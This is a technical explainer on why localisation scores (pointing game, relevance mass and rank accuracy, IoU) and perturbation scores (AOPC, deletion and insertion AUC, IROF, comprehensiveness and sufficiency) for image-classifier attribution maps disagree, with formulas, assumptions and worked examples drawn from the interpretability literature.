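# Why localisation and perturbation scores for attribution maps disagree, and how to use them together

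## What is an attribution map, and what do the two kinds of score ask of it?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one number for each label on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Most current ones are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of weights learned from labelled pictures. The raw number for a label is its logit, and a final step usually turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Anyone with the model can inspect its weights, but doing so does not explain why it labelled a particular picture "fire engine".

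An attribution map assigns a number, called the relevance, to each pixel or patch of a picture. The number is meant to represent how much that pixel or patch contributed to the model's output. People usually view the map as a coloured overlay, so it is also called a saliency map or heatmap. The output being explained is called the target score. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes the usual convention for classifiers, in which the target score is the probability or logit of the class that the model predicts for the original picture, and that class stays fixed when the model is given altered versions. If the model predicts "dog" for the original picture and "ball" for an altered version, the target score is still the score for "dog".

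Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, took a photograph containing a Pomeranian and a tennis ball and covered one part of it after another with a grey square. The classifier's top label was "pomeranian" for most positions of the square. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". Plotting the drop for each position of the square gives an attribution map that peaks on the face.

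Suppose an annotator has traced the dog's outline. The pixels inside it form a mask, the set of pixels that annotators, or the program that generated the scene, have marked as the object of interest. In a medical scan, the mask might cover a lesion. A localisation score compares the attribution map with the mask. A perturbation score measures how the target score changes as parts of the picture are altered in the order the map gives, usually starting with the most relevant. The Pomeranian map would do well on both, since the face lies inside the outline and covering it lowers the target score.

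### Five ways to make a map

The grey-square method is called occlusion. The relevance of a spot is how much the target score falls when the square covers it. The method requires many runs of the network but no access to its internals.

Gradient maps need a single backward pass. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the derivative of the target score with respect to each colour channel of each pixel, and used the largest magnitude across channels as the pixel's relevance. A tiny change to a high-relevance pixel would change the score a lot, which is not quite the same as the pixel having contributed a lot to the score.

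Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the difference with a one-input model. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as the input does, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output is 1 entirely because of the input. Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline (typically an all-black picture) to the real picture. It then multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel's real and baseline values. The resulting relevances add up to the target score for the real picture minus the target score for the baseline.

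*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) builds its map from the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. These are small grids that record how strongly each learned pattern appears at each place in the image. The method weights each grid by the average gradient of the target score with respect to the grid's values, adds the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero. It then stretches the result, which may be only 14 by 14 cells, over the whole image.

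*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. LRP passes the target score back through the network layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. In its basic form, LRP conserves the total, so the pixel relevances sum to the target score, and a pixel that counts against the class receives a negative relevance.

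### Plausibility and faithfulness

We can ask whether the Pomeranian map highlights what a person would expect, and whether the classifier's output depends on what the map highlights. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard names for these properties. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, which concerns language models, a separate text generator trained on explanations that people wrote supplies a rationale for each of the model's decisions. The rationales may read very well, but nothing ties them to how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg call it dangerous to confuse the two properties, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. For example, a developer might suspect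 that an image classifier relies on a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but isn't part of what the label means. An unfaithful map that highlights the object would not help the developer find the shortcut, and could falsely reassure them that there isn't one.

Only faithfulness is about the model. Plausibility relates the map to a person's expectations, and once the map exists, one can measure its overlap with a mask without running the model. A program that accurately outlined every dog would get a top score on that test but reveal nothing about any classifier. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) makes the same point, that "a heatmap is not a segmentation mask", with a handwritten 3. A map that highlights the entire digit matches the object but doesn't explain the classification, because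 the highlighted pixels alone do not separate a 3 from an 8 or a 9. The paper's example of a useful map marks the middle bar and also the blank paper on the left, where an 8 would have ink.

Plausibility can still be evidence. If there is independent reason to think that the model uses only the object, then a map that misses the object is probably wrong. But this inference depends on that assumption, and Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) point out in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that neural networks are known to also use context outside the bounding box.

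Faithfulness can't normally be judged by comparing the map with the true one, because there is no true map. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explaining language models, attributes the difficulty to the fact that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they use proxies that rest on different assumptions. That is only part of the difficulty, because even when the function is completely known, there can be more than one defensible way to divide the credit among its inputs.

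Sundararajan and colleagues give a small example of this. Let the output be the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, and let the baseline be zero for both, so that the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is smaller all along the path and the output changes only with it. The Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing, raises the inputs from the baseline one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results. Whichever input is raised second produces the whole change, so each gets one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective. Occlusion would give each input a relevance of 1, because resetting either to zero brings the output down to zero, and the total would be twice the change to be explained. None of these answers is wrong about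 the function, and the choice between them is unlikely to be clearer for a network with millions of weights.

Without a true map, a bad test result is hard to interpret. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of an empirical test that distinguished between a misbehaving attribution method, a misbehaving model and an artefact of altering the data, so they turned to axioms instead. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is incompletely specified. "Accurately reflects the model's behaviour" leaves open which comparisons count and how to combine them, so two reasonable measures of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, even when both use the model's output. They prove this for, among others, a measure of whether the model's score falls when the marked parts are deleted and a measure of whether it holds when only the marked parts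 are kept. If a picture contains two fire engines, a map that marks only one might pass the second test and fail the first.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by designing tests in which they know what the model could or should have used. Rao and colleagues, for instance, disconnected some input regions from the output, so any relevance assigned to those regions must be an error. This method doesn't determine how relevance should be divided among the regions that remain connected.

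### Where the two families of score came from

Localisation scores grew out of a different task, weakly supervised object localisation, which means finding objects with a network trained only on labels for whole images. Simonyan and colleagues used their gradient maps for this task in the paper that introduced them. They expected the pixels with the largest gradients to lie on the object, so they grew a region from those pixels by colour, drew a box around it and entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was not limited to whole-image labels. The map was a means of drawing the box, and the challenge did not test whether it explained the classifier.

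The pointing game has the same background. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, gave each method the name of an object in a crowded scene and counted a hit when the map's highest point fell on an annotated instance of it. They say that their ultimate aim goes beyond explaining a classifier's decision, and that they want maps that are good for localisation. In one of their failure cases, a picture of a sink, the map peaks on the faucet, which they put down to how often faucets and sinks appear together. That peak is a miss for localisation, but it may well show correctly what the network was using.

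Perturbation scores began with Bach and colleagues, who deliberately chose not to judge attribution maps by object masks. To test LRP, they flipped pixels in handwritten digits from black to white or white to black, highest relevance first, and tracked the score for the true digit. In one version they flipped only blank pixels outside the strokes that LRP had marked as important. The score fell quickly, and the 3s turned into 8s. They give this evidence that pixels off the object mattered as their reason for not using masks. They also admit that digits mildly favour their method, since people and classifiers are likely to use similar features there.

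Samek and colleagues extended pixel flipping to colour photographs by replacing small square regions with random values. They summarised the result as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average fall in the target score as regions are replaced. They did not try to imitate human judgement of heatmaps, because they cared about relevance to the classifier's decision. Suh, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram*, note the practical advantage that perturbation scores need no annotation and so apply to many more datasets, whereas localisation scores reflect human knowledge of where a model should attend.

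Papers tend to drop that "should" when they report the scores. Selvaraju and colleagues define a good visual explanation of a predicted class partly as one that localises the class in the image, though they test localisation and faithfulness separately. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists AOPC under "localization metrics", next to the pointing game and two scores for how much of the relevance lies inside a mask, and says they all measure fidelity, its term for faithfulness. A reader who relied on that grouping would expect the scores to agree.

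Both kinds of score drew objections soon after they were introduced. Sundararajan and colleagues observed in 2017 that a network's score may drop after pixel changes merely because it has never seen such a picture in training. They also observed that box-based tests penalise a map for showing context the model used, such as the leaf under a cabbage butterfly. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) combined these objections in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. They wrote that the purpose of an explanation is to account for the current decision, which may rest on context or on biases in the dataset. A perturbation test tracks how the prediction changes on a different picture, and a localisation test checks whether the map finds an object, so either can miss that purpose. As a remedy, they rendered artificial scenes in which the background carries no information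 about the answer.

Nobody has that control over ordinary photographs and scans, where the same map can do well on one kind of score and badly on the other. If the model used the object and the map showed this correctly, one would expect the marked pixels to lie inside the mask and the target score to fall when someone alters them. There are several possible reasons why only one of these happens. The model may have used the background, or it may have used the object while the map is wrong about which part. The altered pictures may be so strange that the model's response to them means little, or the mask may leave out something that the label depends on. The two scores alone do not distinguish these cases, and a developer would want to respond to them very differently, because a model that relies on the background may need retraining, while a faulty test is no evidence against the model.

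## How do localisation scores work, and what do they assume?

Let the picture have N pixels, K of which are in the mask M, and let R(p) be the relevance of pixel p.

### The formulas

In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its most relevant pixel lies in M. The accuracy over a set of maps is

hits / (hits + misses).

Zhang and colleagues note that a map can score a hit without highlighting the whole object, and that the result does not take into account how often the classifier is right. The details vary between papers. *There and Back Again* (2020), a comparison of maps made by backpropagation, allows the map's peak to miss the object by up to 15 pixels. It also averages the accuracy over classes so that a common class doesn't dominate. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, describes the pointing game as widely adopted.

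Because only the peak counts, a map that spreads its relevance over the whole picture can still score a hit. *Score-CAM* (2019), which proposed a relative of Grad-CAM, therefore introduced an "energy-based" pointing game. It adds up the relevance inside the object's bounding box and divides by the total. Arras and colleagues later gave the same ratio the name relevance mass accuracy (RMA):

RMA = (sum of R(p) over the pixels in M) / (sum of R(p) over all N pixels).

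*Score-CAM* used boxes and Arras and colleagues used outlines, but a score's name doesn't reliably show which was used. In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) report "RMA" with boxes for ImageNet photographs. This is exactly the energy-based pointing game, so readers can treat RMA and the energy-based pointing game as the same score.

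Arras and colleagues also defined relevance rank accuracy (RRA), which ignores the size of the relevances and uses only their order. Take the K most relevant pixels, as many as the mask contains, and count how many of them lie in the mask:

RRA = |top K pixels ∩ M| / K.

Intersection over union (IoU) comes from object detection and compares two regions. To get a region from an attribution map, one picks a threshold and keeps the set S of pixels above it. Then

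IoU = |S ∩ M| / |S ∪ M|.

The result depends on the threshold. Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues (2024), in *REVEX*, a framework for explaining video classifiers, tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the one with the highest IoU. This avoids an arbitrary choice, but it somewhat inflates the score because they use the same mask to choose the region and to evaluate it.

All four scores run from 0 to 1, as long as no relevance is negative. RRA and IoU are closely related. If the threshold puts exactly K pixels in S, and the RRA is r, the intersection has rK pixels and the union has 2K − rK, so the IoU is r/(2 − r). An RRA of 0.72 then corresponds to an IoU of 0.56, and the two scores rank maps of the same picture in the same order. They can rank maps differently when S is much larger or smaller than the mask.

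### Turning a raw map into one positive number per pixel

Gradients and LRP give three relevance values per pixel, one for each colour channel, some of which may be negative. The formulas above require one non-negative number per pixel. With negative values, RMA can exceed 1, so it is no longer a share. For example, if the relevance adds up to 3 inside the mask and −1 outside, RMA is 3/2.

Arras and colleagues found no agreed way to combine the channels, a step they call pooling. They tried ten pooling functions and reported the best result for each method and each score. Pahde and colleagues used two of these functions on the same kind of task, in which a network answers questions about pictures of simple 3D shapes, such as what material a small cyan sphere is made of. One function drops the negative values and squares the rest:

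R = max(0, R₁)² + max(0, R₂)² + max(0, R₃)².

The other takes the largest magnitude:

R = max(|R₁|, |R₂|, |R₃|).

The first discards evidence against the answer, while the second counts it as heavily as evidence in favour. For LRP applied to the same network on simple questions, the first gave an RMA of 0.83 and the second 0.46. RRA barely changed, at 0.70 and 0.71.

Squaring probably accounts for much of that difference. Suppose a picture has four pixels, one inside the mask with relevance 3 and three outside with relevance 1 each. The RMA is 3/6, or 0.5. If we square the relevances first, it is 9/12, or 0.75. Squaring gives strong pixels more weight, so it raises the RMA of a map whose strongest pixels lie inside the mask and lowers it if they lie outside. It doesn't change how positive relevances rank, so the RRA in this example is 1 either way.

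Rescaling can matter just as much. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) shifts and stretches each map to range from 0 to 1 before computing the energy-based score. Only the shift affects the score, because stretching leaves ratios unchanged. For example, a map might have relevance 1 on the object, which covers a quarter of the picture, and 0.5 everywhere else. Its RMA is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.375), or 0.4. After rescaling, the background has relevance 0 and the RMA is 1.

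A constant background of this kind may explain why two scores for D-RISE differ so much in *G-CAME* (2023), which compares explanation methods for object detectors. D-RISE's maps peaked inside the correct box 86% of the time but had only 18.4% of their relevance there. D-RISE extends RISE, which runs the model on many randomly masked copies of a picture and gives each pixel the average target score over the copies in which it is visible. A pixel that makes no difference therefore gets the average score, which is above zero, and a picture contains many such pixels. Unless someone subtracts this background first, the RMA will be low even if the map ranks the pixels perfectly.

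### Mass, rank and a few extreme pixels

The table below shows the four scores for invented maps of a 10,000-pixel picture in which a dog's mask covers 1,000 pixels. Pixels with equal relevance are ranked in random order, and IoU uses the threshold that gives the highest score.

| Where the relevance lies | Pointing game | RMA | RRA | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the whole picture | hit 10% of the time | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
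| Evenly over the dog | hit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Evenly over the dog's face (200 pixels) | hit | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Evenly over the dog, plus ten background pixels with 100 times the relevance | miss | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In the last row, ten stray pixels hold as much relevance as the whole dog, so they halve the RMA and turn the map's hit in the pointing game into a miss. They take up only ten of the top 1,000 places, so the RRA falls by 0.01. Arras and colleagues found that RMA generally varied more than RRA from question to question, and they attribute this to RMA's sensitivity to outliers.

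Which score is better depends on what the stray pixels represent. RRA is better when they are numerical noise, because they barely affect it. But if the model really did base its answer on ten background pixels, RMA would reflect that, while RRA would hardly change.

Results from Arras and colleagues show how far RRA and RMA can diverge. On questions about large objects (masks of more than 1,000 pixels), plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM had the same average RRA, 0.55, but the average RMA was 0.82 for gradient maps and 0.29 for Grad-CAM. The comparison is imperfect because the study tuned each method separately for each score, and for RMA the gradient maps used squared gradients. The gap in RMA still makes sense, because squared gradients concentrate the relevance in a few pixels, while Grad-CAM spreads it out. The last convolutional layer of this network has a grid of only 7 by 7 cells, so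 one cell covers about 330 pixels of the picture. The small objects in these scenes average 189 pixels, so Grad-CAM could hardly get a high RMA on them even if it picked out the right cell every time.

### Large masks give high scores

In the first row of the table, every score equals the dog's share of the picture. This holds in general. If every pixel has the same relevance c, the relevance inside the mask is cK and the total is cN, so

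RMA = cK / cN = K/N.

A randomly chosen pixel lies in the mask with probability K/N, so the pointing game and RRA have the same baseline. Marking the whole picture also gives an IoU of K/N. If the mask covers 80% of the picture, an uninformative map gets an RMA of 0.8.

An RMA score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the mask. In Arras and colleagues' scenes, the mask for a simple question averages 428 of 16,384 pixels, so a uniform map would score about 0.026. Grad-CAM's average RMA on these questions was 0.09, which is poor but more than three times the uniform map's score. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* reports energy-based scores between 47.8% and 52.4% for six methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. If the boxes covered about half of the average photograph, a uniform map would score about as well as any of the six.

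The same effect makes it risky to compare scores across datasets. Pahde and colleagues applied one variant of LRP to the same network architecture on two photo datasets and got an RMA of 0.71 on ImageNet and 0.40 on Pascal VOC. The ImageNet masks were boxes, while the Pascal VOC masks were outlines, which cover less of the picture, and many Pascal VOC photos contain several objects. The lower score therefore doesn't show that LRP explains the second network less well.

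Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, correct for size by dividing the share of relevance inside the box by the box's share of the picture:

size-corrected ratio = RMA × N/K.

A uniform map now scores 1 whatever the size of the mask, and a score of 5 means that the mask holds five times as much relevance as its area would suggest. However, the maximum depends on the size of the mask. If all the relevance lies inside, the ratio is N/K, which is only 1.25 for a mask covering 80% of the picture. In the scenes of Arras and colleagues, the masks for simple questions range from 40 to 2,040 pixels, so the maximum would be about 410 for the smallest mask and 8 for the largest. A plain average over such a dataset would mostly reflect the smallest objects. Reporting the RMA alongside the uniform baseline avoids this problem.

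An earlier measure, in *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), divides the average positive relevance per pixel outside the box by the average inside it. The ratio also equals 1 for a uniform map, but falls towards 0 as relevance moves onto the object.

Even a size-corrected score can favour maps that point to the centre of the picture, because photographers tend to put their subject there. A "map" that always points to the centre can do well in the pointing game without any model, which Arras and colleagues mention as a weakness of the game. A soft blob in the centre would get a size-corrected ratio above 1 on most pictures with a central object. Pahde and colleagues added Pascal VOC to their experiments because ImageNet has this bias towards the centre. The rendered scenes of Arras and colleagues largely avoid it because they contain three to ten objects placed at random. For ordinary photographs,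 the simplest precaution is to report the score of a centre point on the same masks.

### What has to be true of the mask and the model

The formulas for localisation scores use relevances, a mask and pixel counts, but not the model's output. A program that merely outlines dogs could therefore get a top score, and a localisation score is evidence of faithfulness only under some assumptions about the mask and the model.

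One assumption is that the mask is correct, but boxes often aren't. *Analyzing Classifiers* gives the example of an aeroplane taking off, whose slim, slanted shape leaves a lot of sky in its box. If the aeroplane fills a quarter of the box, a map that spreads all its relevance evenly over the box has an RMA of 1 against the box and 0.25 against the outline. *Score-CAM* acknowledges that outlines would be more accurate. But even a perfect outline may leave out something useful to the network. Arras and colleagues exclude objects' shadows from their masks, though they admit that a network could use a shadow to work out an object's shape.

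It can also be unclear which objects belong in the mask. Arras and colleagues built several masks for their complex questions, which involve relations and comparisons between objects. The narrowest contains only the objects that the question singles out as unique, a wider one adds every object selected at any step towards the answer, and the widest contains all the objects in the scene. The average RMA of Integrated Gradients was 0.67 with the narrowest mask, 0.87 with the wider one and 0.97 with the widest. LRP scored much higher than Integrated Gradients with the narrowest mask (0.82) but slightly lower with the widest (0.96). Part of the rise comes from the area effect, and part from relevance on objects that the network may or may not have needed.

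A second assumption is that the model uses the masked region. In one example from Arras and colleagues, the network was asked the colour of a rubber ball. The ball was yellow, but the network answered "brown", apparently because it had used a small brown cylinder instead. The map from every method they compared had an RMA of 0.0, even though a map that highlights the cylinder is a good explanation of that answer. Arras and colleagues leave wrong answers out of their evaluation for this reason.

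A model can get the right answer using evidence outside the mask, so leaving out its mistakes isn't always enough. In *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024) trained an object detector on images, 70% of which had a square marker just outside the object's box. The detector came to rely on the marker as well as the object. A faithful map for this detector has to put some relevance outside the box, which lowers its RMA.

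Arras and colleagues defend the assumption for their own network with questions about colour, which can only be answered from the object itself. LRP's average RMA was 0.87 on these questions and 0.85 on all simple questions, and the other two leading methods changed about as little. If the network had often used other parts of the image to judge material or shape, we would expect a larger difference. The argument is reasonable but specific to artificial scenes with a blank background. *Analyzing Classifiers* used its ratio for nearly the reverse purpose, taking the maps to be correct and measuring how much context the classifier used.

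IoU depends heavily on the remaining assumption, that the model uses most of the masked region. If the classifier recognises the dog by its face, as the Pomeranian classifier largely did, then the map of the face in the table is right and the map of the whole dog is wrong. But the face covers a fifth of the mask, so a map of the face alone can get an IoU of at most 0.2, while the map of the whole dog gets 1. In general, a map that marks only a fraction q of the object, and nothing else, has an IoU of q. Researchers often count a map as successful when its IoU exceeds 0.5, which rules out any map that marks less than half of the object, however accurate it is. This may be one reason why Gaya-Morey and colleagues found pointing-game accuracies of up to 53% when their IoU-based scores all stayed below 20%, though maps that were too diffuse or simply wrong could produce the same gap.

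Arras and colleagues designed RMA and RRA to avoid this penalty, and say that both require only that most of the relevance lie on the object. This holds for RMA but less so for RRA, because K is the size of the whole mask. In the example, the face fills the first 200 of the top 1,000 places, and pixels with no relevance fill the other 800 at random. About 65 of those lie on the dog, which gives an RRA of 0.27.

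RMA and the pointing game give the map of the face the maximum score, but they would also give that score to a map of the tail.

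## How do AOPC and other perturbation scores work, and what do they assume?

Computing a perturbation score requires an attribution map, a model that can be run on altered images, and a rule for altering them. If the classifier recognises a dog by its face, a map that highlights the tail would do badly on this measure, because covering the tail barely lowers the target score, even though the tail lies inside the dog's mask.

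### Computing AOPC

Samek and colleagues compute the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) as follows:

1. Divide the picture into regions, such as small squares, and rank them by relevance.
2. Run the model on the original picture, x₀, and record the target score, f(x₀).
3. Replace the contents of the most relevant region and record the target score for the result, x₁.
4. Leave that region altered, replace the next most relevant one as well, and record the score again. Continue until L regions have new contents.
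5. Subtract each recorded score from f(x₀) and average the differences.

As a formula,

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], with k running from 0 to L,

averaged over all the pictures in the dataset. A higher AOPC is better, because it means that the target score fell early.

Suppose the probability of "dog" is 0.90 for the original picture. It falls to 0.40 when we replace the face, to 0.30 when we also replace an ear, and to 0.28 when we also replace a patch of grass. The falls from the original probability are 0, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.62, so the AOPC is 1.72/4, or 0.43. Another map might rank the same regions in the opposite order, giving probabilities of 0.88, 0.80 and 0.28 and an AOPC of 0.185. Both maps end with the same altered picture, so their scores differ only because of the order in which the regions are replaced.

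The term for k = 0 is always zero, so some papers leave it out and divide by L. With 100 steps this hardly matters, but on a four-word text it raises the score by a quarter.

### The settings

Samek and colleagues used squares of 9 by 9 pixels, filled them with random colours, and stopped after 100 squares, which cover 15.7% of the picture. They repeated the process ten times to average out the randomness. Other researchers make different choices, and each choice can change the result.

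The size of the regions matters because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *IROF*, point out that losing a single pixel should not change the output, even if the pixel belongs to an important feature. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) describes how region size can reverse a comparison between two methods: one that finds the few pixels that disturb the network most may do poorly when the test removes whole segments, while one that finds the right segments may do worse when it removes individual pixels.

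The number of steps, L, determines how much of the ranking affects the score. Samek and colleagues used L = 100, which perturbed 16% of the picture, so the order of the other 84% had no effect. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, compared three methods on two networks and found that the curve for Integrated Gradients fell by far the fastest at first but then levelled off. A short test therefore favours Integrated Gradients more than a long one does.

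There is no standard replacement value, and scores computed with different values are not comparable. Samek and colleagues used random colours because they counted a region as highly relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowered the classifier's score. Recent papers often use milder replacements. *MambaLIFT* (2026) uses the mean colour for its main results and repeats the test with a blur. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports results with black, mean-coloured and blurred reference images, and *H-Sets* (2026) fills the gaps by noisy interpolation.

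The target score can be a logit or a probability, and the choice can change how much each perturbation step counts. Suppose only two labels matter, "dog" with a logit of 10 and "cat" with a logit of 2. Replacing one region lowers the dog logit to 6, and replacing a second lowers it to 2. The logit falls by the same amount each time, but the probability of "dog" goes from 0.9997 to 0.98 and then to 0.50, so the first region seems almost irrelevant when measured in probabilities. The probability of "dog" can also fall while its logit stays the same, if altering a region raises the logit for "cat".

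Papers also differ in how they rank pixels with negative relevance. *MambaLIFT* ranks pixels by the absolute value of their relevance, so it removes strong evidence against the class early, which may raise the target score. Ranking by signed value removes that evidence last.

### Reversing the order, and filling a blank picture

Altering the least relevant regions first gives a second curve, which should stay high for as long as possible. *MambaLIFT* subtracts the area under the most-relevant-first curve from the area under the least-relevant-first curve. In the dog example, the least-relevant-first curve has an average height of 0.715 and the most-relevant-first curve has an average height of 0.47, so the difference is 0.245. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) uses the same difference under the name Symmetric Relevance Gain, and describes it as more reliable than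 either curve alone, because the separate curves can rank explanations inconsistently when the replacement value changes. A random map scores zero on average, because reversing a random order gives another random order.

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the two best-known scores related to AOPC. For the deletion score, they set pixels to zero, most relevant first, until the whole image is blank. They then take the area under the curve (AUC) of class probability against the share of pixels removed, where a lower area is better. For the insertion score, they start with a heavily blurred copy and restore the original pixels in the same order, so a higher area is better.

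Deletion AUC is close to AOPC turned upside down. The formula for AOPC can be rewritten as

AOPC = f(x₀) − average of f(xₖ),

and the average height of the curve is, apart from the treatment of its end points, the area under it. If both tests remove the whole picture in the same steps with the same replacement value, they rank maps of that picture identically. In practice AOPC often stops early, and then it ignores the part of the curve that deletion AUC still counts.

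Insertion is similarly close to the least-relevant-first order. A blank picture with its top 10% of pixels restored is the same as the original with its bottom 90% blanked out, so the two curves contain the same pictures in opposite order. This only holds if the starting canvas matches the replacement value, which it does not in Petsiuk and colleagues' tests. They found that a blurred canvas works better for insertion because, on a plain one, the classifier may predict a balloon if the first restored region is oval. They rejected blurring for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

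On ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 network, RISE maps did better than Grad-CAM maps on both scores, with a deletion AUC of 0.108 against 0.123 (lower is better) and an insertion AUC of 0.727 against 0.677 (higher is better). RISE's random masking resembles the deletion test, which might give it an advantage. But sliding-window occlusion also resembles the test, and it had the worst results of the four methods on both scores, at 0.142 and 0.662.

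Deletion and insertion reward somewhat different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which proposes the HSIC attribution method, found that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion. It uses this to explain why HSIC scores best on deletion and RISE scores best on insertion. The paper favours deletion because it starts from the real picture, while insertion starts from a canvas unlike any real picture. This is a fair point about the first steps, which matter most for a good map, but deletion also ends with a blank picture.

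### Superpixels and words

IROF (iterative removal of features) addresses the dependence between neighbouring pixels by removing superpixels, which are irregular segments of similar colour. Rieger and Hansen rank the segments by average relevance, replace them one by one with the dataset's mean colour, and divide the target score after each replacement by the original score. The IROF score is the area over the resulting curve, averaged over pictures. Dividing by the original score keeps pictures that the model classified with high confidence from dominating the average.

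To show that superpixels help, Rieger and Hansen tested how clearly each score separated gradient maps from random choice on 40 pictures, after replacing a tenth of each picture with the mean colour. The p-value was 0.0000036 for IROF, 0.009 for the square regions of Samek and colleagues and 0.04 for single pixels. With black instead of the mean colour, the p-value for IROF rose to 0.12, worse than the 0.06 for single pixels. Rieger and Hansen write that all the p-values are below 0.05, but these two are above it in their table. The advantage of superpixels in this test therefore depended on the replacement value.

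Researchers who work on text usually report two related scores, which DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language models, define for a set of words r that an explanation selects:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone).

Comprehensiveness should be high, since removing the words that mattered should lower the target score. Sufficiency should be low, since those words alone should support the prediction. When the explanation assigns a relevance to every token (a word or part of one), DeYoung and colleagues select the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results, as in AOPC. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) averages over similar levels, keeping between 5% and 50% of the tokens for sufficiency.

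If one removes words one at a time instead of in these groups, comprehensiveness is AOPC with the most relevant words removed first, and sufficiency is AOPC with the least relevant removed first. Reporting both is more informative than reporting a single AOPC figure because a map can pass one test and fail the other, as does the map that marks only one of two fire engines.

### Only the order counts

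AOPC, deletion AUC and insertion AUC use relevance only to decide the order in which regions are changed, so any rescaling that keeps this order leaves the scores unchanged. In the four-pixel example of the previous section, squaring the relevances raised the RMA from 0.5 to 0.75, but it doesn't change the AOPC if each pixel is its own region.

*Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022) demonstrates this with a map of a bird photograph. They multiplied the map's values by larger and larger constants and applied a softmax, which concentrated the relevance on a smaller and smaller area. The four maps look very different but have identical deletion and insertion scores. Someone who saw the most concentrated map would probably conclude that the network used a single spot, and neither score could show that this was wrong.

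Regions that contain several pixels are an exception. Suppose region A has pixels with relevances 3 and 0, and region B has two pixels with relevance 2. Their averages are 1.5 and 2, so B is perturbed first. If we square the pixel values before averaging, the averages become 4.5 and 4, and A is perturbed first. The AOPC stays the same only if the regions keep their order.

Some perturbation scores do use the size of the relevances. Gomez and colleagues proposed Deletion Correlation, the linear correlation between each region's relevance and the fall in the target score when that region is removed. For maps of the same ResNet-50 network, RISE scored 0.57 and the five other methods scored between 0.31 and 0.36. Insertion Correlation, the equivalent for restored regions, was slightly negative for all six. Gomez and colleagues say these low values do not show that the methods are unsatisfactory,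 because nobody had designed them for this property. Infidelity, which Shanklin and colleagues discuss alongside comprehensiveness and sufficiency, multiplies each change to the input by the relevance at that point and adds up the products to predict the fall in the target score. The infidelity is the mean squared error of this prediction over many perturbations. A map that puts the regions in the right order but gives their relevances the wrong sizes can therefore have a perfect AOPC and a poor infidelity.

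### What a random order scores

Removing regions at random also lowers the classifier's score, so even a useless map usually has an AOPC above zero. Samek and colleagues therefore plotted every AOPC relative to a random order. LRP scored above the random order on all three datasets, but gradient maps scored below it on SUN397, a collection of scenes. The classifier was trained on a different dataset, and they attribute the result to gradients being unreliable on pictures unlike the training data. They also found smaller gaps between the methods and the random order on scenes than on ImageNet photographs, because a cluttered scene has evidence for its label almost everywhere.

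DeYoung and colleagues averaged the scores of ten random orders for each dataset. On movie reviews, the random orders averaged 0.058 for comprehensiveness and 0.330 for sufficiency. LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's outputs for altered copies of the text, scored 0.187 and 0.093. LIME's sufficiency was worse on e-SNLI, a dataset of short sentence pairs, at 0.389, but still better than the random average of 0.487 on that dataset.

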